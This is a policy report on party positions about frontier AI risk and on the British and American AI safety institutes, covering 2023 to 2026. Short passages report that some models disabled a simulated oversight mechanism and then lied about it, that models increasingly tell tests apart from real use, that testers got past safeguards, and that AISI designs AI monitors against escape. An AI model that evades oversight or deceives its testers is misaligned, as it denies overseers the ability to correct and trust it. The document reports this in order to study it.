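# Political parties on frontier AI risk and national AI safety institutes

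## The risks, the institutes and what counts as a party's position

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write, program, read images and carry out long tasks on a computer, whereas older systems did one job, such as recognising faces. Since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies to test frontier models. These bodies are generally called AI safety institutes, whatever their official names. Over the same years political parties have begun to argue about how dangerous frontier AI is and how much economic growth or national power a country should risk for the sake of safety.

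*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report for the World Internet Conference (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. This suits analysts, because last year's leading model soon becomes ordinary as the technology improves. It suits lawmakers less well, because a company needs to know before it trains a model whether a law will apply. Bills therefore often set a numerical threshold.

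### Misuse, accident and loss of control

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of essential systems. People may use AI to cause such harm on purpose, an AI system may cause it by accident, or people may lose control of the system. The broadest survey of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written by more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report classes loss of control as a malfunction, but it is useful to separate it from ordinary accidents because the remedies differ.

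Misuse is the risk with the most evidence behind it. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that acts by itself over many steps) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, though it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. With biological and chemical weapons, the fear is that a model will give untrained people expert-level laboratory instructions. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule this out in their own tests. Nobody knows how far material obstacles would still stop a novice.

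The risk of accidents depends on what people hand over to AI. Bengio and colleagues point to agents in finance and energy management, where a mistake can take effect before anyone steps in, and to groups of agents that may all fail in the same way because they run on the same underlying model. The documented failures are far less severe than a catastrophe. In one study, for example, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

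Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system, is the most disputed risk. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They say three conditions would have to hold: the system has the necessary abilities, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans; it tends to use them harmfully; and somebody has deployed it where it has the access to do damage. Researchers have seen parts of this in the laboratory, where some models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Some experts think loss of control could lead to human extinction, while others find it implausible. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that systems still lacked the necessary abilities, but they were working from research published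 before December 2025, and models have improved a good deal since.

People use the terms for AI risk differently. Qiao and colleagues use "catastrophic and existential risks" mainly for loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities, and they put crime and attacks on critical systems under other headings. So two politicians who both warn of catastrophe may mean different risks and want different laws. One who worries about a homemade pathogen may be content with strong safeguards and tight control over who can use a model, while one who worries about loss of control may want limits on what companies build.

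### AI that builds AI

The speed is partly due to AI companies now using AI to do their research. The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a feedback loop in which better models do more of the research, which in turn yields better models. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI builds more capable AI with little or no human involvement. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it had not reached that point and that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

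METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. It reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

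The doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also cannot check much of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

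Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave frontier models the harder task of inventing a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test was an early version and covered only one technique, but the result fits reasonably well with the METR findings. AI was clearly speeding up research in the autumn of 2026, and people were still supplying much of the direction.

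For governments, the problem is timing. The AI Security Institute warns that faster progress could bring the abilities needed for cyber or biological misuse sooner, and could outpace efforts to measure those abilities and test safeguards against them. Anthropic adds that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control of AI. Journalists immediately connected the finding to politics, and Scripps News reported it the day METR published, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

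People who call for limits on AI development may want a slowdown, a temporary pause, or a legal ban on building a particular kind of system. Some proposals target superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Bills define the term differently, and the definition determines which systems a ban would cover.

### What an institute does with a model

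An institute first needs access to the model, preferably before its public release. Testing before release is called pre-deployment testing, and either the developer or an outside body can do it. Rachovitsa describes in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* how the British institute, and later the American and Singaporean ones, secured access through partnerships with leading AI companies. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) report in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that in 2026 the British institute was the only body outside the United States to receive early access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

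The testers then look for dangerous abilities. They decide what to find out, such as whether the model can break into a computer network or help a beginner plan a chemical attack, and choose tasks that would show it. Much of the skill lies in elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. A model that fails a task may succeed with clearer instructions, extra tools or more computing time, so a careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives guidance on elicitation and on handling settings, scoring and logs so that different evaluators' results can be compared.

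Safeguards, the measures that stop a model from answering harmful requests or catch those requests before they reach it, need separate tests. In a practice called red teaming, testers act as attackers and, for example, rephrase a forbidden question or break it into steps that look innocent. Bengio and colleagues found that such tricks had become harder but still sometimes worked. The results on abilities and on safeguards only make sense together. A model that could help with a pathogen is a worse problem if its maker publishes its weights, the numbers that make it run, than if it stays on the maker's own servers behind safeguards that work. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards more easily and nobody can recall the model.

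Finally, the institute reports its findings. If it tells the developer before release, the developer can still fix the flaws. The public may be told less than the developer. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withhold hazardous biological or cyber data and details of how they got past the safeguards. Publishing those could help attackers and could also spoil the test, because the questions might end up in later models' training data. France's institute advises evaluators with little time or money to start from the decision a test will inform and ask which results would change it.

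Bengio and colleagues stress that pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict a model's risk in real use. They also report that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

### Testing by agreement and the power to compel

Rachovitsa explains that governments wanted their own institutes because companies' tests of their own models did not give enough oversight. But if an outside tester has no legal powers, the company can refuse access, offer it late or attach conditions. For example, when METR, a private group, studied Anthropic, the company could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it.

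A regulator with the right powers can demand documents, order changes and penalise a company that refuses. Whether an institute is this sort of body can be judged from its mandate, meaning the tasks and legal powers a government gives it, but not from its name. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that companies' management of AI risk was still largely voluntary, with a small number of jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into legal duties. One argument for the voluntary approach is that a company may show more to scientists who cannot fine it. The approach also carries little political risk, because a party can praise its national institute for years without saying what should happen when a test goes badly.

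### The international network and its change of name

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), declaring a "shared ambition to develop an international network". The ten were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network started work in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were the European Commission, Kenya and all of the ten countries except Germany and Italy. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations and planned joint work on research, testing and guidance, along with help for countries with less capacity. China, which had endorsed the declaration of the first AI safety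 summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, did not join.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflected the network's evolving priorities and would help the science of testing keep up with the technology. The press release did not explain why the network dropped the word "safety", a change that the news service MLex put in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

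Britain had dropped the word "safety" from its own institute's name in February 2025, and the United States did the same in June. According to Rachovitsa, the two governments had already proposed a new name for the network, but the other members had rejected it. She also notes that the United States stayed out of the second and third joint testing exercises. It seems likely, then, that politics as well as science influenced the network's change of name.

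The practical effect is harder to see. The AI Security Institute listed the same ten members in July 2026, when the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document. Rachovitsa thinks the British and American institutes now deal only with security, which she defines as protection against outside threats and malicious actors, whereas safety also covers unintended harm. Her claim is too strong for Britain, whose institute was writing about recursive self-improvement in November 2026.

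### One test, three descriptions

Names matter because they are part of framing, the choice of which risks and benefits to stress. Cavanaugh and Singer, for example, describe British access to Mythos in three ways within a few paragraphs. They use the language of safety when they compare the institute's tests to crash-testing a car, and the language of security when they explain early access as a way to discover vulnerabilities before the models enter critical infrastructure. They also call such access an enabler of growth, with a national industry of more than 12,500 people in AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems, around the institute.

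Suppose a test shows that a model can find serious flaws in widely used software. A politician who stresses safety can ask the developer to hold the model back until its safeguards work. One who stresses security can have the flaws repaired before a hostile state finds them, and may want the model for the country's own defenders. One who stresses growth can point out that firms will buy AI more readily when a trusted body has examined it. All three may vote for the same budget, but they are likely to disagree about whether the company should be free to release the model.

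### Evidence for a party's position

Most of what politicians say about AI does not commit them or their parties to anything. A law that a party has carried through parliament is the best evidence of what it wants, because the party had to choose a text and answer for its drawbacks. Even so, a law may contain concessions to a coalition partner or to the other chamber.

A recorded vote ranks next. It shows which members supported a measure and which broke with their party, though members sometimes vote on a large package in which AI is a minor item. The manifesto, or whatever programme the party has formally adopted, ranks below a vote. It represents the whole party's position, but it is a promise, and one made before an election can become outdated because AI changes so quickly.

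A leader's statement carries less weight than a manifesto, since the leader can drop it the following week, but it is often the newest evidence. A minister's statement shows the government's line, which may not be party policy. The weakest evidence is a bill or a remark from a single member. Such a bill can attract worldwide attention without the backing of the member's own leadership. A party that has published nothing on frontier AI has no known position, which is different from opposing regulation.

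Dates matter as much as rank, particularly for the autumn of 2026, when positions changed within weeks. With that in mind, the same five questions apply to every country:

1. Which risks do the parties name? Fraud, job losses and loss of control are all "AI risks", but only some of them are catastrophic.
2. What do they weigh against those risks? It may be growth, national power, or the fear of falling behind a rival.
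3. What is the national testing body called, and has the name changed?
4. What may that body do, by agreement with companies or by law?
5. What changed when a new government came to power, or when events forced the subject onto the agenda?

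## Britain, 2023 to mid-2026: the institute and its change of name

Britain opened the first national AI safety institute in November 2023, under a Conservative government that preferred testing AI to legislating on it. Labour came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the most powerful models. By May 2026 it had renamed the institute and linked it more closely to national security, but had not published a bill to introduce those rules.

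### From a growth fund to an institute

Rishi Sunak became prime minister a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At the time, Britain left existing regulators to deal with the uses of AI in their own fields. As Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, Sunak's government kept to this approach in March 2023 and argued that specific rules for large models would be premature. It also put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce. The taskforce's original purpose was mostly economic. It was supposed to give Britain its own AI capabilities and help firms and public services adopt reliable models.

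Within months the government had turned the taskforce towards safety. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause on training systems larger than OpenAI's GPT-4. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and all three met Sunak the same month. In June Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety. He also chose a new leader for the taskforce, Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had warned against a race to build AI with general human abilities.

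Britain's list of AI risks included loss of control from the beginning, as the least likely item. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given on 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak (2023) named the risks of chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. He added that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, through what some people call superintelligence. He told the public not to lose sleep over this and pointed out that some experts thought it would never happen.

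Sunak said he would not rush to regulate because he wanted a presumption in favour of innovation and doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He also did not want AI companies "marking their own homework", because they were competing to build the best models quickly and only governments could properly assess threats to national security. An institute seemed to solve the problem, since it would let the state learn what the models could do before deciding about laws. However, the state could test the models only if the companies gave it access.

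### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. Some Conservatives objected to inviting China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. China attended and endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the United States and the European Union. Ritchie and colleagues count 29 signatories and call the declaration the first joint commitment on global AI risk by all the leading AI nations.

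In the main passage, quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing, the signatories warned of "substantial risks" from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They agreed that understanding these risks was urgent. They took on no legal duties, but they arranged further summits, joint work with developers on testing, and a scientific report, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

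On the second day Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described it as the taskforce on a permanent footing. Markson's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023) reported that only the safety research and testing moved to the institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept the taskforce's other jobs, which were finding uses for AI in the public sector and building up British capabilities. The division was sensible because the people who tested the models no longer had to promote them.

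In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government planned tests in four areas:

- abilities that could help someone misuse a model, for example in cybercrime or in making chemical and biological weapons;
- effects on society, including biased outputs, discrimination, manipulation and loss of privacy;
- the strength of safeguards and of a system's own security;
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

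Under the last heading, the government also considered tracking whether people could use AI to create more powerful AI, an early official interest in what later became the debate on recursive self-improvement. DSIT said the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions.

Peter Kyle, then Labour's shadow technology minister, thought this was too little. He called Sunak an "inaction man" who had warned the public of grave national security risks and then declined to act on them, and he demanded binding requirements for companies that build powerful AI. The Conservatives moved partway towards his position in February 2024. According to the law firm CMS's *How might AI be regulated following the UK general election?* (2024), the government accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures and set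 out a case for binding requirements on the few developers of highly capable general-purpose models. It still wanted to understand the risks better before legislating.

### The 2024 manifestos

Sunak then called an election for 4 July 2024. Labour was the only one of the five main national parties to address frontier AI directly, promising in its manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". CMS noted that this resembled the Conservatives' February proposal, but the Conservatives had left that proposal out of their own manifesto. They wanted Britain to be a "world leader in innovation" and offered to invest in large computing clusters, partly to support research into the safe and responsible use of AI. Tucker (2024), in *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*, recommended the Conservatives to voters who wanted fewer restrictions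 on innovation.

The Liberal Democrats proposed a "clear, workable and well-resourced" framework for AI across all sectors. Their main concerns were privacy, bias and openness in the public sector, but they also wanted to agree international standards for assessing risk and for testing, monitoring and auditing AI. The long version of the Greens' manifesto called for a "precautionary regulatory approach" in line with Europe's, but the web version did not mention AI. Reform UK did not mention AI, so it had no known position in 2024. Among the parties from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, Tucker found that the Democratic Unionists wanted stronger rules to protect democracy, the Scottish National Party wanted ethical and transparent use in public services, and Plaid Cymru had no pledge on AI.

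Tucker thought the earlier panic about AI was subsiding, and the manifestos support that view. None of the pledges he and CMS describe deals with mass-casualty weapons or loss of control, although Sunak had spoken publicly about both eight months earlier. Labour said which companies it wanted to regulate but not what danger the rules should prevent. This made its promise easy to support but left much to settle after the election.

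### A bill that did not arrive

Labour won, and on 17 July 2024 the King read out its programme for the new parliamentary session. Bond reported in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The programme included no such bill. The Stack's *King's Speech* reported that the Conservatives attacked Labour for a "mystery bill" that they said would cause job losses and months of uncertainty.

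Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing investment, particularly from American companies that could easily go elsewhere. Kyle, now technology secretary, said he was dealing with companies that spent more on innovation than the entire British state, and he recommended some humility. Labour had also promised the highest sustained growth in the G7, but its own commitments left it little room to tax or borrow. AI was one of the few remaining ways to make the economy and public services more productive, so ministers had good reason not to upset the firms that supplied it.

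In January 2025 the government accepted nearly all of the 50 recommendations in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which it had commissioned from Matt Clifford, an organiser of the Bletchley summit. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, wrote that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate". By then the new government had come close to Sunak's position of October 2023, although it still intended to legislate. It told Parliament that it would keep expanding AISI, establish it in law and consult on a bill.

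The government never held the consultation. In March 2025 Feryal Clark, then the AI minister, said that the government was still refining its proposals. In June the *Guardian* reported that ministers had dropped a short bill in favour of a more comprehensive one in the next session. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) reports that by November the government was telling the Lords that it could not confirm any timing. On 3 December Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, told the Commons science committee that she was thinking of "specific areas where we may need to act" rather than "a big all ...".

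Kendall's answer reasonably answered people who wanted one law for every use of AI, but it did not address the manifesto promise, which concerned a handful of companies. If the *Guardian*'s report was right, ministers had expanded the bill before deciding it was too big.

The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, again contained no separate AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*). The government chose to deal with AI in other legislation. DLA Piper's *UK the King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026) gives the example of the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let firms try out new products, including AI, in controlled conditions. The measure is meant to help innovation and puts no duties on frontier developers.

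### Paris, Munich and the new name

On 11 February 2025, while the promised bill was still officially planned, Britain refused to sign a declaration on AI that around 60 countries signed at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The previous government had signed the declarations at Bletchley and at the 2024 Seoul summit. According to the House of Lords Library, the Paris declaration dealt mainly with inclusivity and sustainability.

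Three days later Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, keeping the same abbreviation. The two decisions were consistent, since Britain had just stayed out of an agreement about inclusion and was now telling its institute not to work on bias. Ritchie and colleagues think the new name may also have reflected a wish to match allies' language after Donald Trump's election victory. The American institute did not change its name until June, so Britain was not copying it.

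The press release that accompanied Kyle's speech, the UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the risks as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and one of its first subjects would be how to stop people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The press release did not mention loss of control, one of the four areas from 2023.

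Kyle nevertheless said the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth, who now chaired it, said it had concentrated on security from the start. In the same press release, the government announced an agreement that its Sovereign AI unit had negotiated with Anthropic on using AI in public services and research. Different teams handled safety testing and economic promotion, but the government presented the two to the public together.

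On 24 February Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, with a fuller account. He said other programmes in his department, including a competition for ways to make AI fairer, would deal with bias. He had told AISI to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. He also restored part of what the press release had left out. Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this. He treated it as a future risk and did not use the words "loss of control".

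In a statement to Parliament that day, Kyle argued that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

### Whether the work changed

Kyle was right about misuse and safeguards. AISI continued to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, and by December 2025 it had tested more than 30. Kanishka Narayan, by then AI minister, said in reply to a Commons debate that companies were using the results to strengthen their safeguards, for instance on cyber tasks and biological weapons (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety*, 2025). The criminal misuse team added to this work without replacing any of it.

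Research on loss of control became a larger and more visible part of the programme. The House of Lords Library describes two teams. The control team designs and tests safeguards meant to keep an AI system in check even if it tries to escape supervision. In one, a second AI monitors the first and flags suspicious behaviour for a person to examine. The alignment team funds research on training systems to do what people intend, preferably by methods that still work when humans can check very little. In December 2025 AISI reported that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a group of funders distributing £15 million for this kind of research.

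On bias, however, Kyle's claim does not match the plans of 2023, which show that the priorities had not always been the same. Sunak had promised that the institute would look at everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. DSIT had listed discrimination among the subjects of its early tests and had suggested that the institute might build tools to find bias in training data. The institute may not have done much about these plans before 2025.

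Budget and staff numbers are less useful for checking the claim. The original £100 million was far more than the United States or the European Union had given their institutes, and in January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Colgrain said that AISI had more researchers than any similar body in the world. But a large institute can still move people from one subject to another, and Kyle gave no budget or staff figures in the press release, the letter or the statement. The £15 million for alignment research is the clearest sign that work on loss of control did not lose resources, though the government is only one of several funders.

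Ritchie and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that the institute's fundamental objectives had not changed. The later research supports that conclusion for catastrophic risks.

### The critics and the government's reply

The best-founded criticism seemed to concern the institute's independence more than its list of risks. Khlaaf (2025), chief scientist at AI Now, an American research institute, saw the link with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain wanted to use frontier AI in its military and intelligence services. She thought this would itself endanger national security, because such models have weaknesses that attackers can exploit and may reveal sensitive training data. She welcomed the possibility that AISI would examine these problems, but feared it would do so superficially and give the systems "a clean chit before they are ready". She wanted evaluators who were insulated from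 partnerships with industry.

Critics in Parliament mostly objected to the narrower remit. Shockat Adam, an independent MP, argued on 10 December 2025 that the government was protecting AI systems against outside attack while overlooking harms that developers build into them, according to the parliamentary monitoring site Westminster Brief's transcript. In the same debate Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat technology spokesperson, described safety as a consumer matter and thought the new name undermined both safety and security. Her party colleague Lord Clement-Jones complained in the Lords on 8 January 2026 that the government had confused two different ideas.

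The government's answer on bias, that another part of the department could handle it, was fair. An institute with a limited number of specialists has to choose what to work on, and few other public bodies can test a model's knowledge of biological weapons. Its answer on independence was weaker. Ministers argued that working closely with the companies gave AISI access and led to changes in the models. In a written answer of 28 April 2026, included in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan repeated that the institute's findings led to "tangible changes" before release. This shows that cooperation can be useful, but not what would happen if a company refused to make a change.

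### Calls for a law and a ban, December 2025 to May 2026

In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, said that his agency had to prepare for possible future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The warning helped members of both Houses raise the subject. So did ControlAI, a campaign group backed by more than 100 parliamentarians, which briefed several of the speakers. None of the debates that followed ended in a vote, and members spoke for themselves or for their front benches.

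Many speakers wanted the law that Labour had promised. In the December debate, which the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed opened, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked for a bill requiring evaluations of frontier models before release. Collins also asked for a bill and proposed an international AI safety agency based in Britain. Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, accused the government of damaging business confidence by repeatedly putting off its decision. He warned against the EU's approach and did not call for binding rules on frontier models.

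Narayan replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI "at the point of use", where the risk arises and action is most practical. Data protection, equality, competition and online safety law already applied. He would not give a date for a consultation. On 8 January Clement-Jones interrupted another minister, Lord Leong, to ask whether this approach exempted the companies that develop general-purpose AI. Leong answered that AI has many layers, from data centres to finished products, and that the government was still working out which to regulate. He also doubted that one bill could cover everything. Parallel Parliament (2026) republishes the official record of the exchange.

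Some people outside the government agreed with it. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, compared regulating AI as a technology to regulating the wheel instead of the car. Ritchie and colleagues reply that governments regulate both the makers and the users of medicines and aircraft. They add that a developer knows far more about a model than its customers do and can change it at the source. They take more seriously the objection that Britain is a fairly small market and a company might leave instead of complying. They therefore recommend rules close to those of the EU and to what companies have already promised to do.

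Other members wanted to stop superintelligence. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, asked the government on 8 January to prevent its development in Britain and to seek an international prohibition. Lord Goldsmith, also a Conservative, supported a prohibition until people knew how to control such a system. Baroness Bennett of the Green Party was sceptical about predictions of human-level AI and preferred to talk about society's dependence on fragile power and data networks.

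Three weeks later the Labour peer Lord Hunt opened a debate on an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He pointed out that countries had agreed nuclear and chemical weapons treaties in difficult times. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, called a moratorium and binding international rules "our only hope", and Clement-Jones backed a prohibition until there was scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, would have welcomed a moratorium but thought it impossible while Trump was in the White House.

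Lord Markham, speaking from the Conservative front bench, argued against a moratorium. He said that nuclear weapons are hard to build and easy to detect, yet North Korea obtained them anyway. Superintelligence, he argued, would need fewer resources and be easier to hide, so a one-sided moratorium would hold back the West and let a hostile state or a terrorist group develop it first. He preferred heavy investment in testing and in ways of switching a dangerous system off. His claim that superintelligence would be easier to hide is doubtful because, as Goldsmith had said on 8 January, the most advanced systems depend on chips that manufacturers can make only with a very small supply of specialised machines, which governments can use to monitor and control development. Markham's objection to one-sided action is stronger, but Hunt had asked for an international agreement.

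Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer with no party, also thought a moratorium could not be enforced. He suggested that the government consult on giving AISI a basis in law and compelling companies to open their models for testing. Labour had planned something similar a year earlier. Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, did not take up the suggestion. She said that one of the institute's priorities was tracking abilities that might help AI evade human control. She also said that voluntary collaboration was the best way to proceed and that she could not speculate about legislation, and argued that being competitive in AI would keep Britain "safest of all". Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence* records that on 3 February the government told the Lords it would legislate "where necessary", without stifling innovation.

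The arguments had changed little by 20 May 2026, a week after the second King's Speech without an AI bill. According to a transcript by Westminster Brief, Dodds told the Commons that pre-release testing by AISI had not stopped Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. AISI mainly tests for other kinds of harm, but her example did show that a test alone cannot stop a release. Narayan answered that some of the images were already illegal and that discussions on further policy were continuing. He added that AISI had examined Anthropic's Mythos model before its release. When the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked where the AI bill was, he pointed to progress on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* and gave no date.

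## The US institute under Biden and Trump

The United States announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, the same week Britain opened its own. The American office has since had three names under two presidents. It has never had the power to make a company submit a model for testing, and its budget was still only $10 million a year in 2026. The White House has made bigger changes to what it wants from the office and how closely it directs the work.

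### An institute inside a standards agency

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden, a Democrat, signed an executive order on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. An executive order instructs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and any later president can cancel it. Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards, to write guidelines for building AI safely and for red teaming.

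He also placed one legal duty on developers. Under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence, they had to tell the government when they trained very large models and give it the results of their red-team tests. The provisional threshold was 10^26 computing operations, probably more than anyone had yet used to train a model. Biden defined the models that concerned him by three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, powerful cyber-attacks, and the evasion of human control through deception. Loss of control was therefore on the official list of risks from the start, as it was in Britain.

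The institute was created separately from the order. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it in London on 1 November, the day the Bletchley summit opened, and the Commerce Department put it inside NIST. The department asked the institute to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, find ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide environments where researchers could test AI. NIST suited the institute because companies were used to working with NIST on voluntary standards and it had no record of punishing them.

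Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in its 2024 spending law, a small fraction of what Britain had given its taskforce. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House adviser who had worked on Biden's order, became director in February 2024. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher known for his work on alignment, became head of AI safety that spring. More than 200 companies, universities and other organisations joined a consortium that advised the institute, giving it access to many more experts than it could afford to employ.

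In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release, and to work with it on research into risks and safeguards. That November the American and British institutes published the results of a joint test of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test covered the model's biological knowledge, cyber skills and ability to help develop software and AI. The American testers also used publicly known methods to get past most of the safeguards they tried. The test showed that a small office could find real weaknesses when a company cooperated, though Anthropic was free to decide what to do about them.

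### The Republican platform and the repeal

The Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's order in the platform it adopted in July 2024. The party called the order dangerous, complained that it held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and said it wanted AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform did not mention the institute or any danger from AI, catastrophic or otherwise.

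Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as he had promised. Three days later he ordered his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it and to write an AI action plan within 180 days (Federal Register, 2025). That December he issued an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), in which he called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

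The repeal ended the reporting duty, the only compulsory part of Biden's policy, before the Commerce Department had finished writing detailed rules for it. The institute stayed open because the department had set it up separately, and the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not depend on the order either. Nobody knew how long these voluntary arrangements would last, and Kelly left in February.

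On 11 February Vice President JD Vance set out the new administration's priorities at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, but by building power plants and chip factories. He argued that excessive regulation could kill an industry that was just taking off, and that when large companies ask for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules mainly protect those companies from smaller rivals. He also promised that AI would create jobs and stay free of ideological bias.

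Vance did say that not all safety concerns would be dropped. But the threats he described came from hostile governments that use AI for surveillance and censorship, and he did not discuss the possibility of people losing control of AI. The United States, like Britain, declined to sign the summit's declaration.

### Lutnick's reasons for a new name

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. He also said the office would make sure commercial AI systems remained secure.

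Carvao (2025), in a comment published by Harvard's Kennedy School, called this language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick wanted both to uphold national security standards and to free companies from them. The new list of tasks largely resolves the contradiction. Lutnick kept the tests for threats to national security and left them voluntary for companies.

The office stayed inside NIST and continued to write guidelines, make agreements with developers and test their models. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the office would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. According to a summary of the announcement by SSTI, which follows federal science policy, its first task was to serve as industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research. Americans for Responsible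 Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, was relieved. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under another name, and as a sign that both parties supported it.

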